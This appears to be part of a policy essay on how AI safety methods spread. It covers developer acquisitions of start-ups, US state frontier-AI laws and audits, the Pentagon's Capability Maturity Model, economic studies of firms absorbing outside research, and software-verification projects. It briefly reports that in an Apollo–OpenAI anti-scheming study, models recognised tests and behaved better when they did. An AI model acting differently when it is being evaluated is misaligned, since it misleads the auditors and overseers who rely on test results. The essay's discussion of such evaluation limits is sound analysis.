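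A frontier developer has different incentives, since it may want a tool for itself. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, a Polish company whose software tracks the training of AI models, and Neptune announced that it would close its service to other customers within months. Neptune's tool was not a safety method, but a similar deal for Goodfire could have left Anthropic, a Goodfire investor, without Goodfire's help.

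A purchase by a developer can end differently. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* describes early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. OpenAI wants to sell cybersecurity, so it would have a reason to keep serving outside customers. A buyer can also give the method away, as Facebook did after buying the software-checking spinout Monoidics.

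Publication offers some protection, because a buyer can't withdraw a paper that competitors have already read. But this protection is limited if, as the case for spinouts assumes, founders know things that the papers leave out. A developer that hires the founders then gets the part of the method that its competitors can't read about.

Selling to a developer still has advantages. OpenAI could have given Goodfire's researchers access to its largest models and a say in how it trains them, and ChatGPT alone has so many users that a method used only at OpenAI could protect more people than one used across Cisco's customers. But OpenAI would have employed the team and could have dissolved it as easily as it dissolved the Superalignment team. By staying independent, Goodfire can take what it learns at OpenAI to other developers, as far as its agreement allows.

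## The case that law and customers matter more than the type of organisation

Start-ups follow their customers, which is why Gray Swan sells filters to businesses and Goodfire works on genomics as well as chatbots. AI developers may do the same. On this view, a developer adopts a costly safety method when a law, a large buyer, an insurer or an industry standard requires it, and it hardly matters who invented the method. Anyone who wants safer models should therefore focus more on creating demand for safety methods than on the design of research institutes.

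Several cases described earlier fit this view. Training from human feedback came from in-house teams, and it spread because customers wanted chatbots that did what they asked. OpenAI's Superalignment team was also in-house, but no customer or regulator was waiting for its results, and the company dissolved it. When export controls took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic had a stronger filter in about two weeks. These people all worked inside leading companies, so the type of organisation can't explain why their work fared differently.

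The Fable 5 case also shows the limits of demand. Anthropic could respond that fast only because its safety researchers had been building such filters for more than a year. A developer without such researchers would have had no filter ready to install when it received the same order.

Insurers can also create demand. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s, and manufacturers sought its approval because insurers and building inspectors looked for it. The start-up AIUC now sells insurance for AI agents that pass an audit against AIUC's own standard. Such insurance may influence businesses that build agents, but it gives an insurer little influence over how a frontier developer trains the underlying model.

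### The Pentagon's grades

The US Defense Department unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on this question. By the 1980s it depended on software that suppliers often delivered late and full of faults. In 1984 it set up the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Air Force soon asked the institute for a way to judge suppliers before signing a contract. Watts Humphrey, formerly of IBM, led the work. The SEI published a questionnaire in 1987 and the full scheme, the Capability Maturity Model, in 1991.

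The model rates how a supplier works, not the software it delivers. At level 1, a project's success depends on whether it happens to have good people. A level 2 supplier plans its projects, tracks their cost and controls changes to the code. At level 3 the whole organisation follows a documented process, at level 4 it measures the results, and at level 5 it uses those measurements to prevent faults. A supplier must meet the goals of every lower level before claiming a higher one. When a government buyer wanted to check a supplier's level, trained evaluators visited the supplier, read project records and interviewed staff.

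About four-fifths of the first 59 sites assessed were at level 1. They had reason to improve because the Air Force and other military buyers were starting to use the grades when choosing contractors. In 1999 the Pentagon made level 3 its goal for suppliers on its largest programmes, and a supplier below that level needed a plan to reduce the risk. Commercial customers began asking for grades too. Indian outsourcing companies, which had to persuade distant clients that they were reliable, pursued them so keenly that by the early 2000s most of the known level 5 organisations were in India.

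Buyers' requirements probably explain most of the Capability Maturity Model's adoption, because far fewer companies adopted another method from Humphrey and the SEI that no large buyer required. In this method, the Personal Software Process, which Humphrey published in 1995, programmers log their time and every mistake they make, then use the log to improve. The evidence for it was respectable. Will Hayes and James Over of the SEI studied 298 engineers who took the course, and reported in 1997 that the faults found in testing had fallen by more than half. Keeping such a log is tedious, though, which may also have discouraged companies from adopting the method.

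The type of organisation still mattered a little. The Capability Maturity Model, like Inspect, came from a body with no software business to favour, so competing suppliers had less reason to distrust it.

### Better software or better paperwork

The SEI published the first results itself. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (1994), James Herbsleb and colleagues collected data from 13 organisations using the model. The median organisation raised its productivity by 35% a year and cut the faults reported after release by 39% a year. But each figure came from at most five organisations, and a company whose programme had failed would probably not have volunteered.

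Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter produced better evidence in 2000. They studied 30 products that one large company built over 12 years as its processes matured, adjusting for differences such as size and complexity. A 1% improvement in process maturity was associated with about 1.6% higher quality, measured by faults in the code. It was also associated with slightly faster development and slightly less work, because careful process saved more time on repairs than it took. Studying one company avoids comparing good firms with bad ones, but that company may have improved over the 12 years for other reasons.

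The grade was a much poorer guide for a buyer. Christopher Koch's "Bursting the CMM Hype", a 2004 article in CIO magazine, described companies that advertised a high grade for the whole business when only one part of it had been appraised. Koch also reported that Reasoning, an automated code inspection company, had surveyed 89 applications. Companies that claimed a grade had about as many faults in their code as companies that didn't, and those claiming level 5 had the most. However, when Reasoning sent the code back for repair, only the companies that claimed a grade improved theirs.

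These findings are compatible. A supplier that wants to improve can learn a lot from the model, while a supplier that only wants the contract can learn what evaluators like to read. Suppose 40% of suppliers have good processes, and evaluators pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The share of graded suppliers that are truly good is then:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

If the bad suppliers hire consultants to write their documents and 60% of them start to pass, the share falls to 50%, even though the evaluators are as strict with the good suppliers as before. The Pentagon's demand spread the method but gave suppliers a reason to fake it. AI auditors will face the same problem if they mostly read documents.

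### What the state laws require

A law can require a developer to publish what it does, submit to an outside check, or use a particular method. Only the last requirement guarantees that a method is adopted, and none of the American state schemes in the table includes it.

| Scheme | Starts | What a large developer must publish or report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | None required |
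| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | Annual audit from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | January 2027 | Nothing new | Voluntary |
| Connecticut HB 5222 pilot | October 2027 | Nothing unless it joins | Voluntary, until March 2031 |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer that promises jailbreak filters in its framework therefore breaks the law if it quietly switches them off, and the state's attorney general can seek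 up to $1 million per violation.

This duty could keep a method in use after a developer has adopted it, which has some value because many companies have weakened their voluntary pledges. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because the company is bound only by the commitments it writes down.

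The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this legal condition of release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as following the same template as the California and Illinois laws.

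The main addition in Illinois is the audit. Advocates had pushed for one in the other two states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The developer must also publish a summary of the audit. If the developer has promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests. A less clear but important question is whether an auditor could call a weak test a "material gap".

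The audit resembles the Capability Maturity Model in grading a company's process more than its product. It is stricter in that Illinois can fine a developer, whereas the Pentagon mostly treated a low grade as a risk to manage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first fine would be 0.002% of that revenue. A published audit that found broken promises would probably hurt more, because customers, courts and journalists could use it.

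A federal law could also replace the state's audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how Illinois can accept compliance with federal requirements that are at least as strict. The FRONTIER AI Act, a proposal before Congress, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months.

### Verification by choice

California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot create independent verification organisations but do not require anyone to use them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California law, calls it a voluntary framework. Under that law, an organisation can apply for official status as a verifier by showing its expertise, independence and methods. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

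Connecticut offers developers a small legal benefit for having their models verified. Its consumer protection department can approve up to five organisations to do this, each of which proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and way of measuring it. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer can offer the verification as evidence, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). The evidence must concern the specific harm that the organisation checked for. The developer loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the organisation or failed to make a correction that the organisation required. It can't use the verification against the attorney general.

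The last of those conditions gives a verifier some influence over methods. A verifier could tell a developer to install a better filter, and a developer that refused would lose the evidence it could use in court. The state can also withdraw its approval of a verifier if a model it verified causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, and that harm exposes a serious flaw in its methods. A verifier that approves models too easily therefore runs a risk that the Pentagon's evaluators largely escaped. Still, a frontier developer may reasonably decide that help in a future lawsuit isn't worth giving an outsider access to its systems.

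The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a method. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by attacking them and to document the tests, but it does not specify which attacks to use.

### The accord and the standards body

AI companies have also promised to accept outside checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. The accord allows that these steps might later become law.

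Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it will presumably face little more than embarrassment. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also expected the companies to police each other. They might, since Amazon did report the weakness in Fable 5, but it took export controls to get the model withdrawn.

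Outsiders know even less about an earlier arrangement, a voluntary framework of August 2026 for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it at the White House but that the government did not release the text. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework requires a great deal of testing or hardly any.

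Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

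The founders are modelling the new authority on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it, so expulsion more or less puts a broker out of business. A developer that left the new authority, however, could keep selling its chatbot. The first round of assessments may leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The founders have not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

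A voluntary standard can gain force in other ways. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of industry best practice, so a developer that ignored a well-known standard would have to defend that in public. Buyers such as banks could also write the standard into their contracts, much as commercial buyers adopted the Pentagon's grades. If enough buyers did, the authority might not need the power to expel anyone.

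### Are the methods and the auditors ready?

Demand only helps if somebody can supply what the law requires. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that "momentum is outpacing design". The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share friends, employers and opinions with the people they would check. There is no agreement on what an evaluator should know, and no institution exists to certify evaluators.

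The methods are a bigger problem than the staff. Even a perfectly trained evaluator will get a bad answer from a bad test, and for many questions about AI nobody has shown that the available tests measure what they are meant to. In Apollo and OpenAI's study of anti-scheming training, for example, the models often recognised the tests and behaved better when they did. An auditor who certified a model on such a result could falsely reassure everyone who read the certificate. Kalkar and colleagues also fear that a profitable audit industry would reduce evaluation to checklists.

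The pace of releases makes this worse. By their figures, leading developers release a model about every two months, and in their view a finding should apply only to the version tested. An annual audit would have to cover about six models from one company, or examine the company's process and provide little information about any one model.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or study evaluation methods, so a rush of compulsory audits might well bring them business. This makes their warning more credible, although they also want verification to cover the everyday uses of AI that some of them specialise in testing.

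Supporters of mandates reply that methods and evaluators won't appear until someone has to pay for them. MultiState notes that the 2028 start in Illinois gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Some have begun, including the consultancy Accenture, which is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic. The history of the Capability Maturity Model partly supports this reply. The Air Force had a questionnaire in 1987, well before anyone could show that high grades meant good software, and the SEI later trained the evaluators the scheme needed. But the first study of results came seven years after the questionnaire, and the first fairly careful one came 13 years after it. AI developers will release many generations of models in that much time.

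The Pentagon also had a huge number of suppliers to grade, whereas the Illinois law probably covers fewer than ten developers today. Ten audits a year might support a few specialist firms, but hardly a profession with its own training, examinations and research. This is a good argument for the wider market that Kalkar and colleagues want, in which hospitals, banks and schools would also need evidence about the AI they use. That market would have many more clients, though most of the work would examine how a model behaves in one business rather than how its developer trained it.

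Suppliers also tend to provide whatever buyers want. A developer that has to pass an audit may want a cheap one that finds no problems, especially if it can choose the auditor. An auditor can sell that kind of audit without validating its methods.

Kalkar and colleagues would phase in the duties as methods mature. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. An Illinois auditor could sensibly start in 2028 with questions that already have reliable answers, such as whether the promised filter ran all year and whether the company ran every test it listed. An honest auditor asked whether a model is scheming would probably have to answer that nobody can yet tell.

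## Do companies use methods invented elsewhere?

A law can require a developer to use a safety method, but the developer's engineers still have to make it work, and often someone outside the company will have invented it. People who favour in-house safety teams argue that company researchers ignore most outside work, and that the methods they do try tend not to fit because the inventors never saw the company's models, data or users. People who favour institutes, government laboratories and start-ups reply that companies in every industry borrow many of their ideas. They can point to the tests from Gray Swan, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute that developers already use.

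Both sides could be right, since a company can borrow constantly and still pass over most of what outsiders offer. Economists have studied this kind of borrowing for decades. Their best-known studies aren't about AI safety, but they address the same two complaints, that companies are unable or unwilling to use outside work.

### What a company has to know first

People learn most easily when a new subject is close to one they already know. Students who know one programming language, for example, learn a second faster. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that the same is true of companies. A company's own research therefore not only produces inventions but also teaches its staff enough to understand inventions made elsewhere.

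Absorptive capacity is hard to observe, so Cohen and Levinthal looked for signs of it in company budgets. If companies do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Basic science should be harder to absorb than applied science because it usually isn't aimed at manufacturers' problems. Cohen and Levinthal combined 1975–1977 spending data for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey in which research managers rated each science's relevance to their industry on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for a basic science and lower by about 0.08% of sales for an applied science.

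The pattern for outside sources was similar. The importance of university knowledge had the strongest link to research spending, followed by that of knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although the difference between universities and government laboratories was not statistically clear. Cohen and Levinthal also expected contract laboratories to produce knowledge that is easier to absorb, because the client specifies what it needs, but they did not test this.

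This evidence is indirect because it covers firms' research spending, not whether any firm used an outside method. Industries that depend on physics may also spend heavily for other reasons. Still, if the argument holds, frontier developers should be unusually good at using outside work because they employ many researchers.

It also suggests two ways companies can fail to use outside research. A group whose members all share the same specialised knowledge can become so inward-looking that it resists ideas from elsewhere, a habit known as "not invented here". And a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it, because its staff can't tell which new results matter and its managers therefore see no reason to hire people who could. Hiring only partly solves this, because newcomers need time to learn how the company works. If every safety researcher took Bengio's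 advice and left the frontier companies, a company that later decided to rebuild its expertise could find this slow and expensive.

Companies also do research because nobody else is doing it. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that early American corporate research was concentrated among large firms near the technological frontier, especially in sciences where American universities lagged behind. AI developers may be in a similar position, since no university can train a frontier model. A large in-house safety team therefore does not prove that a company is interested in outside ideas.

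### The same discovery, from a university and a company

If companies use less university research, the reason could simply be that universities study less useful things. Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, avoided this problem by using twin discoveries, which a university team and a company team both published at about the same time. Marx and Hsu later did the same in their study of start-ups. Bikard found 39 twin discoveries, reported in 90 papers. For one discovery, Rockefeller University and Millennium Pharmaceuticals both showed that a mutation in a single gene made a strain of diabetic mice obese. When another company, X-Ceptor, patented a treatment for obesity and other diseases, it cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

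X-Ceptor's choice was fairly typical. Bikard examined 479 patents that cited at least one of a set of twin papers, excluding patents from the papers' own institutions. Inventors who did not cite all the twins were twice as likely to cite the company's paper as the university's. After he allowed for the many patents that cited both, the university's paper was 23% less likely to be cited than the company's.

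Inventors discounted even papers from the most prestigious universities, and inventors who worked at universities did so too. The discount seemed to weaken as a discovery got older. In interviews, inventors told Bikard that they distrusted academic results. They explained that a company has more to lose from a mistake, because its scientists need a drug that works while a professor needs a publication.

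This is bad news for outside researchers, but the inventors discounted academic work more than they ignored it. In 43% of the possible citations, they cited the university and company papers together. Most of the 39 discoveries were in the life sciences, and a citation shows that an inventor noticed a paper, not that they used it. Bikard also can't say whether the inventors were wrong, since some distrust is sensible if university results do fail more often.

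An engineer at an AI company could easily feel the same about alignment papers. None of the ten in the pilot study mentioned earlier had independent verification. Bikard suggests third-party replication as one remedy, and it would probably help an outside safety method more than another paper by its inventors would.

AI safety has produced at least one pair of near-twin discoveries. In September 2023 a small group of researchers, none of them at a frontier developer, studied a language model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the model's tangled internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Anthropic published a very similar result the next month. Later papers often cite the two together, which is the pattern Bikard searched for. But patents are unlikely to show which one other companies noticed, because safety researchers seldom apply for them.

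Location may help some outside groups get their methods adopted. Bikard and Marx (2017), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, tracked patent citations to about 10 million academic articles and found that companies give disproportionate attention to university discoveries made in hubs, where an industry is concentrated. Many independent AI safety groups work in London or around San Francisco, close to the developers. A group with equally good ideas in a city with no AI companies may have a harder time getting them adopted.

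### Papers, inventions and people

Universities can offer companies published findings, patented inventions and trained graduates. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) estimated how 3,372 listed American firms responded to each between 1980 and 2015.

A simple comparison would mislead, because a boom in, say, battery technology increases research at universities and companies alike. The economists needed something that changed university research without affecting companies directly, so they looked at the congressional subcommittees that set research budgets. Budgets tend to be smaller when one party dominates the subcommittee, and larger when it has more Democrats. Agencies differ in which sciences they fund, and companies differ in which sciences they depend on, so a change in the subcommittee for health research, for instance, should matter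 a lot to a drug company and hardly at all to a tractor maker. The economists used these changes to predict how much relevant science each firm had available.

In one study, a 10% increase in relevant new PhDs raised a firm's patents by about 3%, while a 10% increase in relevant university patents lowered them by about 2.4%. Relevant published papers had no detectable effect on the firm's patents.

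The figures in the summary of their results are much more dramatic. A one-standard-deviation increase in relevant PhDs raises a firm's patents by 53%, and the same increase in university patents lowers them by 51%. But a standard deviation here is enormous. The average firm had a stock of 266 relevant university patents, and the standard deviation was 512, so the increase nearly triples the stock. The economists also took the slope at the average and extended it in a straight line over that whole distance. Their own model implies that the effect tapers off:

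(1 + 512/267)^−0.256 ≈ 0.76

That is a fall of about a quarter rather than a half. The same correction reduces the effect of PhDs to less than 40%, which is still large.

The negative effect of university patents has two possible explanations. A company might buy a university's invention instead of making its own, which would mean technology transfer is working well. Or a start-up might use the invention to compete with the company. Arora and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the market value of established firms also fell.

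Among frontier firms, the tenth with the most novel patents, university inventions had no negative effect on patenting, and the benefit from PhDs was larger than at other firms. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports a more qualified result for papers. On average, firms showed little direct response to them at the time, but the response was stronger in the life sciences and among firms near the frontier.

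The economists measured what companies invented and published themselves. A developer could read a university's safety paper and change its training without affecting any of these measures, so the study doesn't show that companies ignore papers. But it makes a good case that anyone who wants a company to use a method should try to get people who understand it hired there.

### Four attempts to prove that software works

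Computer scientists have spent decades trying to get companies to use another assurance method, the mathematical analysis of software. Programmers normally test software by running it on examples, but these can miss an input that crashes it. Mathematical analysis can cover every possible run at once. By the early 2000s the theory was good enough to try on real products, and four well-known projects came into use by different routes.

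| Project | Where it began | Route | First major result | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM | Microsoft Research, 2000 | Transfer to the Windows division | Found a known bug, 2001 | By 2004 |
| Infer | London universities, 2000s | Spinout, bought by Facebook in 2013 | Core method published, 2009 | 2014 |
| Astrée | French public research, 2001 | Joint work with Airbus, then sale by a software company | Checked A340 flight software, 2003 | Later 2000s |
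| seL4 | Australia's national ICT research centre, about 2004 | US defence project, then free release | Proof completed, 2009 | 2020s |

**SLAM.** Device drivers are the programs that connect Windows to printers, cameras and other hardware. Outside companies write most of them, but users blame Microsoft when a bad one crashes the computer. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes how Microsoft's researchers set out to check whether a driver followed the rules for dealing with Windows.

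One such rule might be that a driver must release a lock before taking it again. SLAM replaces the driver with a skeleton that tracks only a few yes-or-no facts, then searches every path through the skeleton for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it checks whether the real driver could follow that path. Suppose the driver takes the lock when x is above zero and later releases it when x is above zero. A skeleton that doesn't track x seems to contain a path on which the driver takes the lock but never releases it. SLAM finds that this path is impossible, adds "x is above zero" to the facts it tracks, and searches again.

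The researchers had greatly simplified the problem by checking only that a driver followed particular rules, rather than trying to prove that it did its job. Since every driver uses the same interface, they could write a rule once and apply it to thousands of drivers.

SLAM found its first bug in March 2001, about a year after researchers started writing the software. A Windows manager had supplied the bug as a test. The project was a success by academic standards, but only a few experts could use the tool. When the Windows division joined in the autumn of 2002, its program manager wrongly assumed that the research was finished, and nobody had agreed on what would count as success. Nar Ganapathy, the manager who knew the relevant part of Windows best, helped the team write down which drivers the tool had to handle, how fast it had to be, and how many false alarms were acceptable (one in every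 four reports). In November 2003 Microsoft let outside developers try it at a conference, and almost all of them found a bug in their own code. By the start of 2004, six people in the Windows division worked on it full time.

SLAM had several champions there. Adrian Oney had written a different tool for testing drivers and could have treated SLAM as a competitor, but he spent many hours explaining drivers to the researchers and recommended their work to his managers. Bob Rinne had the budget to hire, and he brought two specialists with PhDs into the Windows division itself, which Ball and colleagues regard as a major milestone.

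SLAM is a fair example for people who favour in-house teams, but it had a lot of outside help. Students from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and other universities built much of it during summer internships, and it relied on software from the University of Colorado and a French public institute. Microsoft had also acquired an earlier error-finding tool, PREfix, by buying the company that made it. PREfix and a companion tool found more than 12% of the bugs that Microsoft fixed before releasing Windows Server 2003. Moving SLAM from Microsoft Research to the Windows division was difficult even within one company, because the two groups had different cultures and different ideas of when a tool was finished.

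Facebook's code-checking tool Infer grew out of university research. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and Imperial College found a way to analyse each part of a program separately, working out what it needs from the computer's memory and what it leaves behind. Some of them founded Monoidics in 2009 to sell a tool based on this idea, and Facebook bought the company in 2013. This approach suits Facebook well because the tool can check a small change without analysing the entire app again.

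"Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook" (Distefano, Fähndrich, Logozzo and O'Hearn, 2019) reports that Facebook at first ran Infer overnight and sent programmers a list of errors, almost none of which they fixed. The team then made Infer comment on each change during code review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of the errors it reported. The analysis had hardly changed, but programmers now saw the results while the code was still fresh in their minds. The founders had also given up on proving that an app was free of errors and settled for finding likely ones quickly.

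Infer's main advocates were its inventors, who had become Facebook employees. They took about a year after the purchase to get it into regular use, though the core method was about five years old by then. Manuel Fähndrich, one of the article's four authors, had earlier been in the Microsoft group that started SLAM.

In 2001 a team led by Patrick Cousot at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, a tool for checking flight-control software. He and Radhia Cousot had published the underlying theory in 1977. Astrée could not handle programs that recurse or request memory while running, but flight-control programs avoid both. An early version raised about 1,200 false alarms on one such program, and the team reduced these to 11 by adapting the tool to the particular calculations in Airbus's code.

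In November 2003 Astrée showed that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of code, contained no errors of the kinds it checks for, such as division by zero. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer. Airbus engineers, notably Jean Souyris, promoted the tool inside the company and published assessments of it. Airbus had already used another French mathematical tool on the software of its A380, so its staff understood this kind of analysis. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that companies adopt outside methods more easily when they already have related knowledge.

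**seL4** is a product that comes with a proof, not a tool for checking other products. NICTA, Australia's national ICT research centre, wrote this kernel, the core of an operating system, and in 2009 completed a mathematical proof that its code did exactly what its specification required. The researchers kept the kernel to about 8,700 lines of code by leaving almost everything else in the operating system out of it. Even so, the proof took around 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel.

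NICTA's spinout, Open Kernel Labs, was meanwhile selling a kernel that was related to seL4 but not formally verified. The company counted more than 1.5 billion mobile devices with it by 2012. Phone makers wanted a small, fast kernel, and most of them evidently didn't need a proof. seL4's big opportunity came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which funded a project, started by Kathleen Fisher, that put it on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers who were given control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the rest. Commercial use of seL4 came much later, for instance in the Chinese carmaker NIO's operating system. In 2021 Australia's national science agency, which had taken over NICTA's researchers, disbanded the seL4 team.

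The company laboratory was not clearly the fastest route. Astrée took two years to produce a result on a real aircraft program. SLAM took about as long to go from its first paper to a prototype, which still ran on only about twenty drivers. Both teams had a user with a definite problem, access to that user's code, and engineers on the user's side who understood the work. seL4 had the most impressive result but the longest wait, because few customers wanted what made it special. Four famous projects can't prove much, though, particularly because such a sample leaves out tools that companies tried and dropped.

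### Safety methods that companies took from universities

Frontier developers do use alignment methods from outside when the methods make their work easier. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on human choices. The Stanford group showed that a developer can do without a separate reward model and calculate each answer's score from the chatbot itself:

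r(A) = β × log(chance that the new model gives answer A / chance that the original model gives it)

β is a number that controls how far the new model may drift from the original. The developer puts these scores into the same preference formula that reward models use, and adjusts the chatbot itself until the predictions fit people's choices.

The French company Mistral used this method on a model it released that December, and Meta used it on Llama 3 in April 2024, less than a year after publication. No outside organisation had to negotiate access, because an engineer could read the paper, write a short program and try the method on the company's own model within days.

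A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a model's internal calculations, such as whether a request is harmful. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes at the University of Montreal in 2016, as a way to understand image-recognition networks. About nine years later, Anthropic built a probe into its second generation of classifiers. Its safety team deserves most of the credit for making this existing method work at scale.

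These cases suggest that outside methods can fit a company's models, but that in-house teams can still be necessary. Both methods reached users through a company's own researchers, who understood the papers and rebuilt the methods for their own models.

By contrast, no developer is publicly known to have adopted the defence that Gray Swan's founders published in 2024, or the anti-scheming training that Apollo studied with OpenAI. Direct preference optimisation saved developers work and made chatbots more pleasant to use. The other two methods require developers to run more training, and they offer protection against failures that most customers have not yet noticed. The difference seems similar to that between the two Australian kernels.

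### Methods that travel with people

A company that wants a method can also hire someone who knows it. Eric Mitchell, one of the Stanford researchers who developed direct preference optimisation, later joined OpenAI. Arora and colleagues' findings on PhDs suggest that such moves matter more than papers.

However, a method's inventor moving to another organisation doesn't guarantee its adoption. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge answers that are too difficult to check alone. Irving took the idea to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, which both researched it. About eight years after the proposal, it is still not publicly known whether any developer trains its best models this way.

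Fellowships let a company and a researcher try each other out. MATS, a programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers for a few months with experienced safety researchers, many of whom work at frontier developers. In 2025 it reported that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety. Anthropic's own fellowship pays people to do safety research with its staff, usually on open-weight models, and to publish the results. Anthropic has said that more than 40% of its first group later joined the company full time.

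A fellowship of this kind deals with several of the obstacles above. The company's researchers see the work as it happens, so they are less likely to distrust it, and the fellow learns what the company needs. A fellowship is good at bringing in talented people, but because the mentors choose most of the projects, it is probably less good at bringing in ideas that the company's researchers don't already like.

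Researchers have been moving into AI companies for a long time. Companies' share of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016, according to a count cited by Arora and colleagues. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, roughly the same share as went into academia. By 2022, about 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. Companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to the index.

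Hiring researchers from outside helps developers adopt outside methods, because they now employ many people who can judge a university's paper. But each move also leaves one fewer researcher outside to invent methods and train students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, and found that students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups. If safety research follows the same pattern, developers will have less outside research to use, even though they will be very good at using it.

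Some people move the other way, from AI developers to other organizations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Nick Cammarata took his ideas about neural networks from OpenAI to Goodfire. Such people know what a developer can realistically use, and one of them may be as valuable to an institute as several good papers.

### Where software is a poor guide

Anyone could try SLAM's method without Microsoft's permission. Two of its interns returned to Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and started similar projects, using the published papers and ordinary programs. Facebook could run Infer on its own code without knowing about a competitor's code, and after it released the tool for free in 2015, other companies could run Infer on theirs.

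Anthropic's researchers warned in *Teaching Claude Why* that a training method is much harder to separate from the company that developed it. A competitor that tried the published method and failed might just be missing some part of it, and an outside institute couldn't test it on a comparable model.

Programmers could also check the software tools' results. When SLAM reported an error, Oney and a colleague looked at the code and either confirmed the error or explained why it was a false alarm, and the researchers used the explanations to improve their rules. Nobody can confirm that a language model has stopped scheming by reading a few lines of code. This makes it harder for an outsider to win a developer's trust and for the developer to know whether its own method works.

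AI systems also change faster than conventional software. Microsoft used SLAM's engine for about a decade before replacing it in the Windows 8.1 release, according to *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014), but an AI safety method may need adjusting within months, when the next model comes out.

These differences matter more for training methods than for tests and filters, because tests and filters can run on a finished model, much as SLAM ran on a finished driver.

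## Which mix of funding keeps research both useful and far-sighted?

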